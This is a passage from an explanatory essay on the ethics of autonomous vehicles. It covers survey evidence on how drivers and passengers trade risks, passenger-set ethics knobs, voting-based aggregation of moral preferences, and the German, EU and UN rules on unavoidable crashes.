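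On average, participants placed the self-driving car closer to the car with fewer passengers. If they had only wanted to avoid collisions, they would have left it in the middle. With five passengers on one side and one on the other, they placed an empty self-driving car about nine steps from where they placed it with one passenger on each side. When they imagined riding in it themselves, the shift was about six and a half steps, but the difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant. They were apparently willing to accept a slightly higher risk of dying to protect a larger group.

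This looks more generous than the preference in surveys for buying a car that protects its passengers, but the sacrifice is also much smaller. Suppose you are driving midway between two cars, with a 10 in a million chance of colliding with each. Moving slightly away from the car with five people and towards the car with one might change these chances to 9.1 and 11 in a million. Your risk would rise from 20 to 20.1 in a million, while expected deaths, including yours, would fall from 80 to about 77 per million. Someone could happily accept this and still refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them.

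Participants seemed to understand that they were accepting a risk. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92% correctly said the middle position was safest. But no one faced actual danger, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose money if their car crashes.

Krügel and Uhl also excluded many people from the survey. An earlier version of the paper reports that only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both questions about the task correctly and could take part. In situations with an empty self-driving car, participants who solved a well-known trick puzzle left more room for the fuller car. If people who failed the entry questions also reason less numerically, the survey may overstate how much the German public cares about the number of passengers.

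Respondents gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the evidence for this was weak. In the survey, a collision was just as deadly for people in cars as for cyclists, so the results couldn't show whether people want to protect cyclists because cyclists are fragile. Their small advantage must have had another reason, such as that they endanger others less.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended this research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. The Moral Machine also found mostly differences of degree between cultures, but its forced choices did not let people express how much extra risk they would accept.

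### Checking the car against people's reasons

A numerical score can leave out considerations that a good driver would notice. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, the law, fairness, comfort, efficiency, local customs and the environment. One expert pointed out that a car allowed to take no risk would never move. Another wanted cars to avoid harming animals as well as people.

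The experts also discussed a case in which a passenger has to reach an important meeting on time and the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty for now, but solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. If the car normally travels at 40 km/h, every kilometre behind the cyclist adds a minute and a half to the trip.

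The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues used the experts' answers to develop a framework in which a car may depart from a rule if following it strictly would undermine important values, as long as the departure is limited and justified.

The framework draws on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. One of its conditions, called tracking, is that an automated system should respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. In the cyclist case, a supervisor could list each person's reasons and check whether the car's behaviour served them. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants not to feel threatened, and the lawmaker drew the lines to prevent head-on collisions. A car that followed the cyclist closely for ten minutes would serve neither the passenger's reasons nor the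 cyclist's. A car that crossed the lines just before a bend would defeat the lawmaker's purpose, even if there turned out to be no oncoming traffic.

This check could reveal problems that a low total cost hides. It could also be used on a learned system, since a supervisor only needs to observe what the car does. But when reasons conflict, the check doesn't determine exactly what the car should do, such as how long it should wait before it may cross the line. The experts disagreed about local customs. One wanted cars to adapt to how people give way in each region, while another wanted them to uphold legal standards despite unsafe local habits.

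The sample is also a limited guide to other people's reasons. Suryana and colleagues recruited their first participants through their own professional networks, and those participants recommended others. The experts could suggest what a cyclist might want, but a study of cyclists might reveal reasons the experts had missed.

### Does the trolley problem return?

Geisslinger and colleagues don't specify the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They hope society will agree on them, and also suggest that different countries or even individual users might want different settings. An individual setting would let a hurried passenger raise the risk to a cyclist who had no say in it. Engineers have no special authority to choose the numbers either. In a doctoral thesis that draws on Hansson, Krügel (2024) calls it a technocratic fallacy to infer that people are competent to decide whether a risk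 is acceptable because they can calculate it.

Choosing the weights can look much like choosing victims. Suppose the risks in the earlier example were 10,000 times smaller, and cars faced that situation a million times. Path A would then lead to about two serious injuries among passengers and ten among cyclists, and path B to about seven in each group. By choosing how much weight to give equality, a designer chooses between about two fewer injuries overall and about three fewer among cyclists. Krügel and Uhl mention that some researchers call such cases statistical trolleys.

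A policy that sometimes puts people at risk may also benefit them, because nobody knows in advance who will be hurt and many people are passengers one day and cyclists another. Someone who only cycles has less reason to accept this argument, so the distribution of risk between groups still matters.

Unlike the trolley, a car in ordinary traffic can also slow down. Suppose staying behind the cyclist would reduce the toll to one serious injury in each group but delay each car by 20 seconds. Compared with path A, this prevents ten serious injuries over the million encounters and adds about 5,600 hours of delay, or 560 hours for each injury prevented. How much weight we give to delay matters more here than the choice between A and B, because it determines whether the car needs to pass at all.

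## Who should settle the policy when people disagree?

Somebody has to decide how much danger to a cyclist a shorter trip justifies, and the people affected will disagree. The policy therefore needs legitimacy as well as acceptance and social acceptability, which means that whoever imposes it must have the right to decide for everyone else. That right doesn't depend on the policy's popularity, since a parliament can legitimately pass a rule that most drivers hate, and a company can lack the authority to impose one that everybody likes.

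In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Pamela Robinson compares moral disagreement with two easier kinds. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their beliefs are evidence about a fact, and anyone deciding for them should try to get the fact right. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and they need a fair compromise. With moral disagreement, it isn't obvious whether to look for the truth, look for a compromise or apply a moral theory.

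Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a car that can't stop for five pedestrians may swerve into one person beside the lane, and 60% of the public say it may. A regulator who applies a moral theory will largely ignore that figure. They might permit the swerve because it minimises deaths, or ask what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be among the five.

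The same survey can lead to opposite rules, depending on whether a regulator counts the answers as votes or as evidence. A regulator looking for a compromise would put the answers through a fair procedure. A simple vote would permit the swerve, while bargaining might permit it only if it saved some larger number of people. A regulator who treats the answers as evidence might give a credence of 0.6 to the theory that only deaths count. With the scores from the earlier example of expected choiceworthiness, that regulator would forbid the swerve, because it would be a very grave wrong if the other 40% were right.

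Robinson thinks applying a moral theory is the weakest approach. A regulator who picks a favourite theory may pick the wrong one, and principles that everyone shares give no guidance where people disagree. Principles that people would accept under ideal conditions are easier to find, but people can disagree about what those conditions are. They can also ask why an imaginary agreement should count if most real people want cars that favour their passengers.

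Robinson finds that neither compromise nor evidence is better in general. Compromise is not clearly better for acceptance, because a method that treats everyone's opinion as evidence also gives everyone a say. Nor is evidence clearly better for reaching the moral truth, because people who disagree about morality often disagree about what counts as evidence for it. Robinson advises choosing whichever approach carries the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and what would be lost by making it. For example, a regulator who inferred the public's ethics from car sales would probably run more moral risk than one who also asked pedestrians. The advice is hard to follow in closer cases, because a regulator needs some moral view to judge which mistakes are serious.

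### Giving passengers a knob

A regulator could let passengers choose for themselves instead of choosing for everybody. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a control with three settings. The altruistic setting sacrifices the passengers to save other people, the egoistic setting does the reverse, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. Passengers could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when they have a child on board.

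The reason for the proposal is legal. Contissa and colleagues think that a human driver who kills several pedestrians to save their own life could plead necessity, but that a programmer who made the same choice in advance, while in no danger, could not. With the knob, a passenger whose own life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence might apply again. The passenger could still owe compensation, and would presumably pay more for insurance with an egoistic setting.

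Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with a continuous scale, which can deal with uncertain outcomes. Its position *x*, from 0 to 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight on another person's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*, the car swerves when

$$x\,p<(1-x)\,q$$

At a setting of 0.6, passengers value their own life at one and a half times a stranger's. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course drops to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. At a setting of 0.95, the car would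 kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

Whoever sets that limit makes an ethical decision for all passengers. The knob also has no effect when the passenger is safe but the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. Contissa and colleagues have the car minimise deaths in that case, so even a car with a knob needs a common rule for choosing among people outside the car.

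Contissa and colleagues expect the knob to make people more willing to use self-driving cars. That would improve acceptance among passengers, but pedestrians can't choose the setting, and passengers have no obvious right to decide how much danger a stranger should bear. The case for passenger choice is strongest at the altruistic end of the scale, where passengers accept more risk to themselves to protect others, although a parent who chooses that setting also chooses it for any child in the car.

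In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović objects that a selfish setting treats other people merely as means to the passenger's survival. Someone who orders a pizza also uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to the arrangement. We can't presume that the driver would agree to be run over to stop the customer's car from crashing into a truck. The objection works in this example because the driver's body stops the car. It works less well if the car swerves onto the pavement to avoid the truck and kills somebody there. The passenger would have been just as safe if the pavement had been empty, so the passenger arguably sacrificed the victim without using them as a means.

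Passenger choice has a different problem in ordinary driving. In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, Himmelreich (2020) asks whether a fleet of self-driving cars should make left turns across oncoming traffic at all. A single turn is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but a large fleet makes so many turns that its developer can expect a significant number of injuries.

Suppose one such turn in ten million injures somebody, and avoiding the turn adds 30 seconds to the trip. Passengers who could choose would nearly always take the turn. Ten million of them would save about 83,000 hours in total and injure one person, who might well be in an oncoming car. People can reasonably disagree about whether the time is worth the injury, but no passenger has to answer that question, because each one compares half a minute with a risk too small to notice.

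### The argument for one mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller argue in *Autonomous cars* that if everyone could choose a setting, everyone would be in more danger. In their model, one car carries one person, another carries two, and the occupants of one car have to die. Under a mandatory setting that minimises deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both cars are set to save their own occupants, the outcome depends on which car gets to choose. Each is equally likely to, so 1.5 people die on average instead of one.

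The table extends this model to mixed settings. It assumes you are equally likely to be any of the three people and your setting controls the car you are in. Each figure is your chance of dying in such a crash.

| | The other car minimises deaths | The other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Your car protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If both cars minimise deaths, you die whenever you are the one travelling alone, which happens a third of the time. The selfish setting would save you in half of those cases, when your own car has the choice. It lowers your risk by 1/6 whichever setting others choose, but if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier one about buying protective cars. Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the state can secure the better outcome, through an industry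 standard that binds manufacturers. According to Bracanović's quotation, the standard's maxim would be "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The argument depends on people having similar chances of travelling alone. If *a* is your chance of being the lone traveller in such a crash, you die with probability *a* under the mandatory rule and 1/2 when both cars are selfish. The rule benefits you only if *a* is below 1/2. A parent who always drives with children would be much safer under the rule. Someone who always commutes alone would be safer if both cars were selfish. Most cars carry only one person, and when two of these meet, one person dies either way, so the mandatory rule saves no extra lives.

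The argument also assumes that people choose a setting only for their own safety. Switching to the selfish setting lowers your own risk by 1/6 but raises the expected deaths among the other two people by 1/3, whichever setting the other car has. If you care about a stranger's life more than half as much as your own, the setting that minimises deaths is therefore the better choice. On the continuous knob, that setting is any position below two thirds. A knob that stopped at 0.6 would save the most people in every crash in this model and still let passengers put themselves first in a crash between two people travelling alone.

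Some people seem willing to take on risk for others. Participants in the German survey accepted slightly more danger to protect a larger group, which Krügel and Uhl take as a sign that the social dilemma may lessen when cars distribute risks. Gogoll and Müller expect altruistic people to switch to the selfish setting once they realise that others are taking advantage of them. But in this model, an altruistic setting saves just as many other people when the other car is selfish, so altruists have no new reason to switch based on the numbers alone. They might still switch out of resentment or because they don't want to protect selfish people.

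Pedestrians don't appear in the model. They bear the danger of selfish settings and have no car to protect them, so they have an even stronger reason to want a limit. Car buyers may resist a strict limit, as the American surveys suggested. A limit that gave passengers modest priority might win more acceptance than strict impartiality, and it would still prevent the worst effects of selfish settings.

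The prisoner's dilemma also doesn't show that a common rule has to minimise deaths. A rule that every car must brake in its own lane would remove the temptation to choose a selfish setting just as well. Bracanović would go further and give cars no rules for choosing one life over another. On this view, a mandatory setting replaces people's moral judgement with the state's in situations where lives are at stake. Such a setting may also cause fear, and Bracanović compares it to the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save at least two patients.

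The lottery comparison is weak for people already in danger on the road, since a rule that lowers their overall risk should leave them with less to fear. The comparison is stronger for someone on the pavement who would have been safe if the car had stayed in its lane. But a car that always brakes in its lane still follows a policy, and somebody must have the authority to set that policy for all road users.

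### Learning how people would vote

If the state is to choose one rule, it could ask the public to vote. People can't vote in advance on every situation a car might meet, so Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 that software should learn to predict their votes. The software learns a model of each respondent's preferences and uses the models' predictions as votes when a new dilemma comes up. Robinson classes this as a form of compromise, because the system settles conflicts between people's ethical opinions by a voting method.

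In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car must hit either two pedestrians crossing illegally or one crossing legally. Each respondent's model gives a group points for every person in it and extra points for crossing legally, and the respondent would spare the group with the higher score.

| Respondent | Points per person | Points for crossing legally | Score for the two | Score for the one |
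|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Average model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the software counts each of the three models as one vote, the car spares the two pedestrians by two votes to one. If it averages the models first, the car spares the one. Voting doesn't account for how strongly Chloe feels, while averaging lets her overrule two other people. Averaging would also give people a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel, if they knew how the software worked.

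In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that nobody can escape moral commitments by combining people's opinions. Designers still have to decide who gets a say, how to measure opinions and which rule to use to combine them. For self-driving cars, they would have to decide whether children may vote, since children cross roads too, and whether a city's cyclists should have more say over its cars than people who live elsewhere.

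The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can always meet all three of the following conditions. An option everyone prefers to another must rank above it, the order of two options must not depend on a third, and no single person may always get their way. Borda voting fails the second condition, which is why an irrelevant extra path could change the car's choice in the earlier example.

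A majority may also win every time. Suppose 60% of people want cars to leave cyclists a gap of one metre and 40% want two metres. If each encounter is decided by a vote between these gaps, cars will always leave one metre. A lottery would give the minority its way in 40% of encounters, but cyclists couldn't predict what a car would do. Averaging the preferences to get 1.4 metres works better here, because a gap can be any size. But averaging can't produce a compromise when a car must either swerve or stay in its lane.

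The objection is more serious if the people who lose the vote also bear the risk. If most voters drive and few cycle, letting cars pass cyclists closely could win broad acceptance even though cyclists can't be expected to live with it. The majority's right to settle the question by itself would also be doubtful. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some parts of a decision should belong to particular people and not to the group. Cyclists could, for instance, have a veto over the smallest permitted gap. Sen showed that such rights can conflict with other reasonable demands on a voting rule, including that an option everyone prefers should win.

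Voters may also be prejudiced, and software trained on the Moral Machine's results would learn to favour people of high status. Its designers could remove status from the models, as long as no other feature served as a proxy for it. They could defend this by pointing out that most people reject the use of status when they can do so in a survey. But favouring executives would be just as wrong if most people supported it, and the designers would then have to overrule the voters on moral grounds.

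The outcome can also depend on which stage of the decision people vote on. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish between evaluating the options, deciding which are permissible, and choosing one of the permissible options. The public could vote on how much weight to give delay relative to danger, on the highest risk a car may impose on a cyclist, or on which of the permitted paths it should take. A majority might give delay a large weight and also support a strict limit on risk. The limit would then keep cars behind cyclists in many cases where the weights alone would make them pass.

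A vote therefore depends on moral decisions that somebody makes beforehand. If software learns the preferences and combines them in a way nobody can inspect, a company can present its own design choices as the will of the public. But if the regulator publishes the voting rule, the list of voters and the factors it removed, people can see those choices and object to them. Baum and Slavkovik accept that voting has a place, provided its assumptions are explicit and open to revision.

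Arguing about the procedure instead of the policy can also help to resolve a disagreement. Robinson points out that someone can be unsure whether the law should require seat belts but certain that a compromise is the right way to settle the question. Similarly, people who will never agree on whether a car may swerve might agree that each of them should have one vote. This fails if they also disagree about the procedure, for example if cyclists reject a referendum because they know drivers will outvote them.

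### What the winners can say to the losers

Cyclists who are outvoted on how closely cars may pass them may want a better reason for the policy than the number of people who support it. Schmidt and Brändle look for such reasons in the political philosophy of John Rawls. They start from reasonable pluralism, the fact that people in liberal democracies hold moral outlooks that are reasonable but incompatible. A politically acceptable policy can't rest on just one of these outlooks, so Schmidt and Brändle would base it on moral beliefs in an overlapping consensus, which people with different outlooks share for their own reasons. They would then use public reason, which means arguing from grounds that fellow citizens could also accept, to turn these beliefs into a consistent policy.

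A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Catholic could all agree that a homeless person's life matters as much as an executive's. That agreement would rule out a preference for high-status pedestrians even if most people voted for it. It would also be wrong for a regulator to forbid swerving merely because the doctrine of double effect forbids it, or to permit it merely because utilitarians count only the total harm. The regulator could still forbid swerving onto the pavement because pedestrians need to rely on cars staying off it. People can accept that reason whatever their religion or moral theory.

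However, the shared beliefs may not be enough to settle the policy. The same three people might agree that every life counts equally, and that those who keep to the pavement shouldn't suffer for a danger that others created. If five people step into the road and one is on the pavement, the first belief seems to favour swerving and the second favours staying in the lane. Public reason excludes some of the arguments on both sides, but it doesn't determine what value of *k* the regulator should use.

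A more strongly political approach gives up the search for a correct moral answer. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Himmelreich wrote that self-driving cars pose "primarily a political problem, not a moral one". On this approach, the regulator should look for terms on which people who disagree can share the roads, and should not impose a policy simply because an expert has shown it to be right. Even if a manufacturer could prove that its cars' left turns do more good than harm, it would still owe the people in oncoming cars a say.

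The political approach can secure legitimacy and still produce a bad policy. Keeling replies to Himmelreich that a society's combined preferences might favour something vicious, and the same objection applies to negotiated settlements. If delivery companies and commuters have well-organised representatives and wheelchair users don't, the companies and commuters may agree on terms that leave wheelchair users too little time to cross the road. Joining the negotiations may not help wheelchair users much if they have nothing to bargain with, so they need a moral argument that the others have to answer.

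Collective reflective equilibrium gives moral theory a larger role. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from surveys, and policymakers look for a position that makes sense of both the survey results and the main moral theories. Robinson counts reflective equilibrium as a way of using disagreement as evidence, because it treats people's judgements as clues to what is right.

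This method would probably keep the preference for saving more lives, which is robust in surveys and which many moral theories support at least when other things are equal. It would rule out favouring executives, which no major theory supports. Age is harder because the survey evidence is mixed and moral theories conflict. A utilitarian can argue that children have more years to lose, and a Kantian can object that a person's worth doesn't decline with age. The people responsible could reasonably leave age out of the policy.

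Panel members would have a lot of power, though, because a panel of utilitarians and a panel of Kantians could start from the same survey and arrive at different but coherent policies. A mixed panel that published its reasons for departing from public opinion would be easier to trust. It would still need authority, perhaps from a parliament that appointed it and could reject its advice.

These methods are better at removing bad policies than at choosing among the remaining ones. Suppose a regulator has ruled out weights for social status, settings that let passengers be completely selfish, and overtaking that exceeds a risk limit cyclists helped to set. It might still have to decide whether a car should wait behind a cyclist for one minute or three before it looks for another route. No moral theory determines the number, and both sides could accept either answer, so the regulator can reasonably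 put the question to a vote.

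## What do laws and official guidelines require?

Governments have already settled parts of a self-driving car's ethics policy, some by binding law and some only by advice. Germany began in 2017 with guidelines that its transport minister promoted as the first of their kind, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which wrote them, had fourteen members, including philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of an automobile club and a consumer federation. No member came from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation.

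The Commission's 20 rules are not legally binding by themselves. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement them. The rules on unavoidable harm created no legal duties for manufacturers until parliament put some of them into law in 2021.

### What the German commission allowed and forbade

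Rule 5 requires engineers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting where the cars operate, improving their brakes and making them drive defensively. Rules 7 to 9 cover the cases that remain.

Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. The Ethics Commission knew this could go wrong, for example, if damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill or other damage cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can already build it into cars and it should reduce harm in most cases.

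Rule 8 of the German Ethics Commission's 2017 guidelines on automated driving states that a choice between one human life and another cannot be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse the driver after considering the circumstances. A programmer has to decide in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the particular crash.

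Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule. It also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who don't.

The Commission's ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with its acceptance of programming that reduces overall harm. The ban follows a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The Commission defended general harm reduction by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may injure a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who, and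 everyone has an interest in the lower overall risk. Similarly, a program that minimises victims could be in the interest even of those it later harms, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a car must either stay in its lane and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill one person on the pavement. The average person might have a lifetime chance of 10 in a million of being among the five and 2 in a million of being the one, so a fleet that always swerves cuts their risk from 10 in a million to 2. But someone who rarely crosses roads and usually walks alone might have a chance of 1 in a million of being among the five and 3 in a million of being the one. The same policy triples that person's risk, so they can't be told that it is in their interest.

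Harder braking, by contrast, lowers the risk to nearly everyone. People who cross more roads benefit more, so the Commission's condition, read strictly, would also rule it out. That seems too demanding, because a policy that makes everybody safer, even by different amounts, gives nobody a reason to complain of being sacrificed.

The Commission itself did not extend the vaccination argument to swerving. It held that a car may never kill one person to save several others, and that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves. It was less sure about cases where everyone is already in danger. For example, a car might be sliding on ice towards three people and be able to steer just enough to hit only one of them. The Commission thought it reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people, but its members could not fully agree and asked for more research.

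### What parliament made binding

The 2021 act on autonomous driving added new sections to Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). A car may drive itself without a driver only if it meets the act's technical requirements, has an operating permit and stays within an area that the authorities have approved. It needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

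- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one of several legally protected interests is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight people by personal characteristics.

These clauses turn rule 7 and the first part of rule 9 into law. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of people not involved in the risk, so the sections on accident avoidance don't determine whether the car may swerve into one person to save five. A manufacturer that programmed the swerve would still have to take into account the criminal law and the constitution, which the Commission relied on. The act also doesn't specify how to weigh passengers against people outside.

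It is more definite about breaking traffic rules. If a car can continue only by violating traffic law, for example because a broken-down lorry blocks its side of a road with a solid centre line, the car must come to a safe stop. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor, who may approve it. The supervisor can also suggest one, but the car must refuse if it would endanger anyone. This resembles the limited, justified departures from the rules that Suryana and colleagues' experts favoured, except that a person has to approve each one. The procedure wouldn't help the car stuck behind a cyclist, which can still continue legally at cycling speed.

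### Age, numbers and the public's preferences

The ban on considering age seems to conflict with the preferences of Moral Machine visitors, who strongly favored sparing the young. In an interview headed "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", TUM asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the Ethics Commission, about the choice between a child and an older person.

Supporters of the ban can point out that the public may not oppose it. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment by age when given that option, although the Moral Machine's sliders suggested otherwise. Supporters can also argue that a person's right to life doesn't weaken with age. If remaining years counted, there would be a reason to program cars to save a healthy 50-year-old over one with cancer, and few people want cars to take health into account.

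The best argument for sparing the young is also about equality. Everyone who grows old was once a child, so a rule that favours children could treat people equally over their whole lives. Suppose the rule lowered everyone's risk of death by 1 in a million in childhood and raised it by the same amount after age 65. People who reached old age would have faced the same total risk, but society would lose fewer years of life. This resembles the vaccination argument, and the Ethics Commission did not explain why that argument should support general harm reduction but not a preference for children.

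But the lifetime argument does not apply to people who are already over 65 when the rule begins. They would face the higher risk without ever having had the benefit. This group would shrink slowly, so the rule would be unfair to some people for decades. Even someone who had benefited as a child might resent living among machines that rank them lower.

The German clause applies only when danger to one life or another is unavoidable, so a government can still protect children in other ways. For example, cars can slow down outside schools and treat a child at the kerb as more likely to run out. Since these precautions would apply on every trip, they would probably save more children than a preference that operates only in rare crashes. The ban on considering age therefore does little to reduce children's safety, and it is the better rule as long as the evidence about public opinion is mixed.

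The Commission's position on counting lives conflicts more clearly with public opinion. A preference for saving more lives appeared in every survey method, and most of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians. The Commission would not impose that sacrifice on anyone. People who agree with the respondents can object that the Commission gave too much weight to a court ruling about the state deliberately killing people on an airliner. Its defenders can reply that constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Parliament did not write the Commission's position into the Road Traffic Act, so the dispute remains open in the law on car design.

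### European rules

In 2020, an independent expert group advising the European Commission made 20 non-binding recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. On this view, regulators may be unable to prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, but its behaviour can be acceptable if it results from the same fair distribution of risk that governs the rest of its driving. The group also wanted the cars to help reduce the inequality between well-protected and vulnerable road users. Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner with these recommendations in mind.

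France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022), an advisory body, similarly discussed the dilemma question alongside road safety and robust technical design, and gave it at most about two pages of its opinion.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the binding European rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. Type approval is the procedure by which an authority certifies a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. Like German law, the regulation forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. It also forbids the car to put the protection of people inside it above the protection of people outside.

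That addition would rule out the selfish settings of the ethical knob. On the knob's scale from 0 to 1, the weight on the passenger's life could be no higher than 0.5. A setting of 0.6 would be illegal, even though it saved the most people in every crash in Gogoll and Müller's model. The regulation sets no lower limit, so a car could give pedestrians more weight than its passengers. The Ethics Commission thought that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. A designer who followed both texts would probably give passengers and people outside equal weight, although neither text states that rule.

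| | German commission's rules | German Road Traffic Act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| People before animals and property | Yes | Human life has the highest priority | Human life has the highest priority |
| Weighting by age, gender or health | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Killing one person to save several | Forbidden, but unresolved if all are already in danger | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
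| Passengers against people outside | No duty to sacrifice oneself; uninvolved people protected | Not mentioned | People outside may not rank lower |

The European regulation also states that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should take vulnerability into account. This can conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. A car can presumably give more protection to cyclists as a group, because cycling is an activity, but frailty is closer to a personal characteristic. If a car must hit one of two pedestrians and one is using a walking frame, the vulnerability clause favours sparing that person, but the ban seems to forbid it. The ban uses "shall" and the vulnerability clause uses "should", so the ban probably takes precedence. The regulation also doesn't specify whether a motorcyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

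To get approval, a manufacturer has to show that its car is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. A car can therefore meet the standard while making some road users less safe. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would injure four occupants and four cyclists, and self-driving cars would injure one occupant and six cyclists. The total falls from eight to seven, so the risk is not unreasonable under this definition, even though more cyclists are injured. Cyclists could appeal to the clause against ranking people outside the car below people inside it, but that clause is in the part of the regulation on emergencies, so it is doubtful whether it applies to how much room a car leaves a cyclist in ordinary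 driving.

Few cars have had to meet these rules so far, because Europe has limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit, but only for automated parking, and left the clauses on unavoidable risk unchanged. A car parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses its path in the direction it is driving. Lawmakers could require this because a car can stop in about 5 metres at that speed. A car on a main road would have to drive very slowly to meet the same requirement.

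### The new UN rules and national positions

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human and manufacturers to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. According to the article, the rules were expected to enter into force about a month later.

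The UN rules for automated driving systems come in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, they contain the same technical requirements but take effect differently. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries that use type approval recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation doesn't affect manufacturers in a country until that country puts it into its own law.

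Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes its general requirements on collisions. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Another is that a car that can't avoid a collision must aim to make it less severe. These requirements conflict when five people step into the lane and one is on the pavement. Swerving makes the outcome less severe but causes a collision with someone who would have been safe. If the first requirement takes priority, the rules contain something like Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether it takes priority, or whether four broken legs are more severe than one death.

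The comparison with a good driver is also loose. A draft of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, calls the competent and careful driver a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they define and apply it, and the guidance does not presume that one approach is better than another. Their choice can affect whether a car passes. If average drivers injure ten people over a certain distance and careful drivers injure six, a self-driving car that injures eight passes a comparison with average drivers but fails one with careful drivers. Records of UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its argument that the car is safe and its monitoring of cars in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

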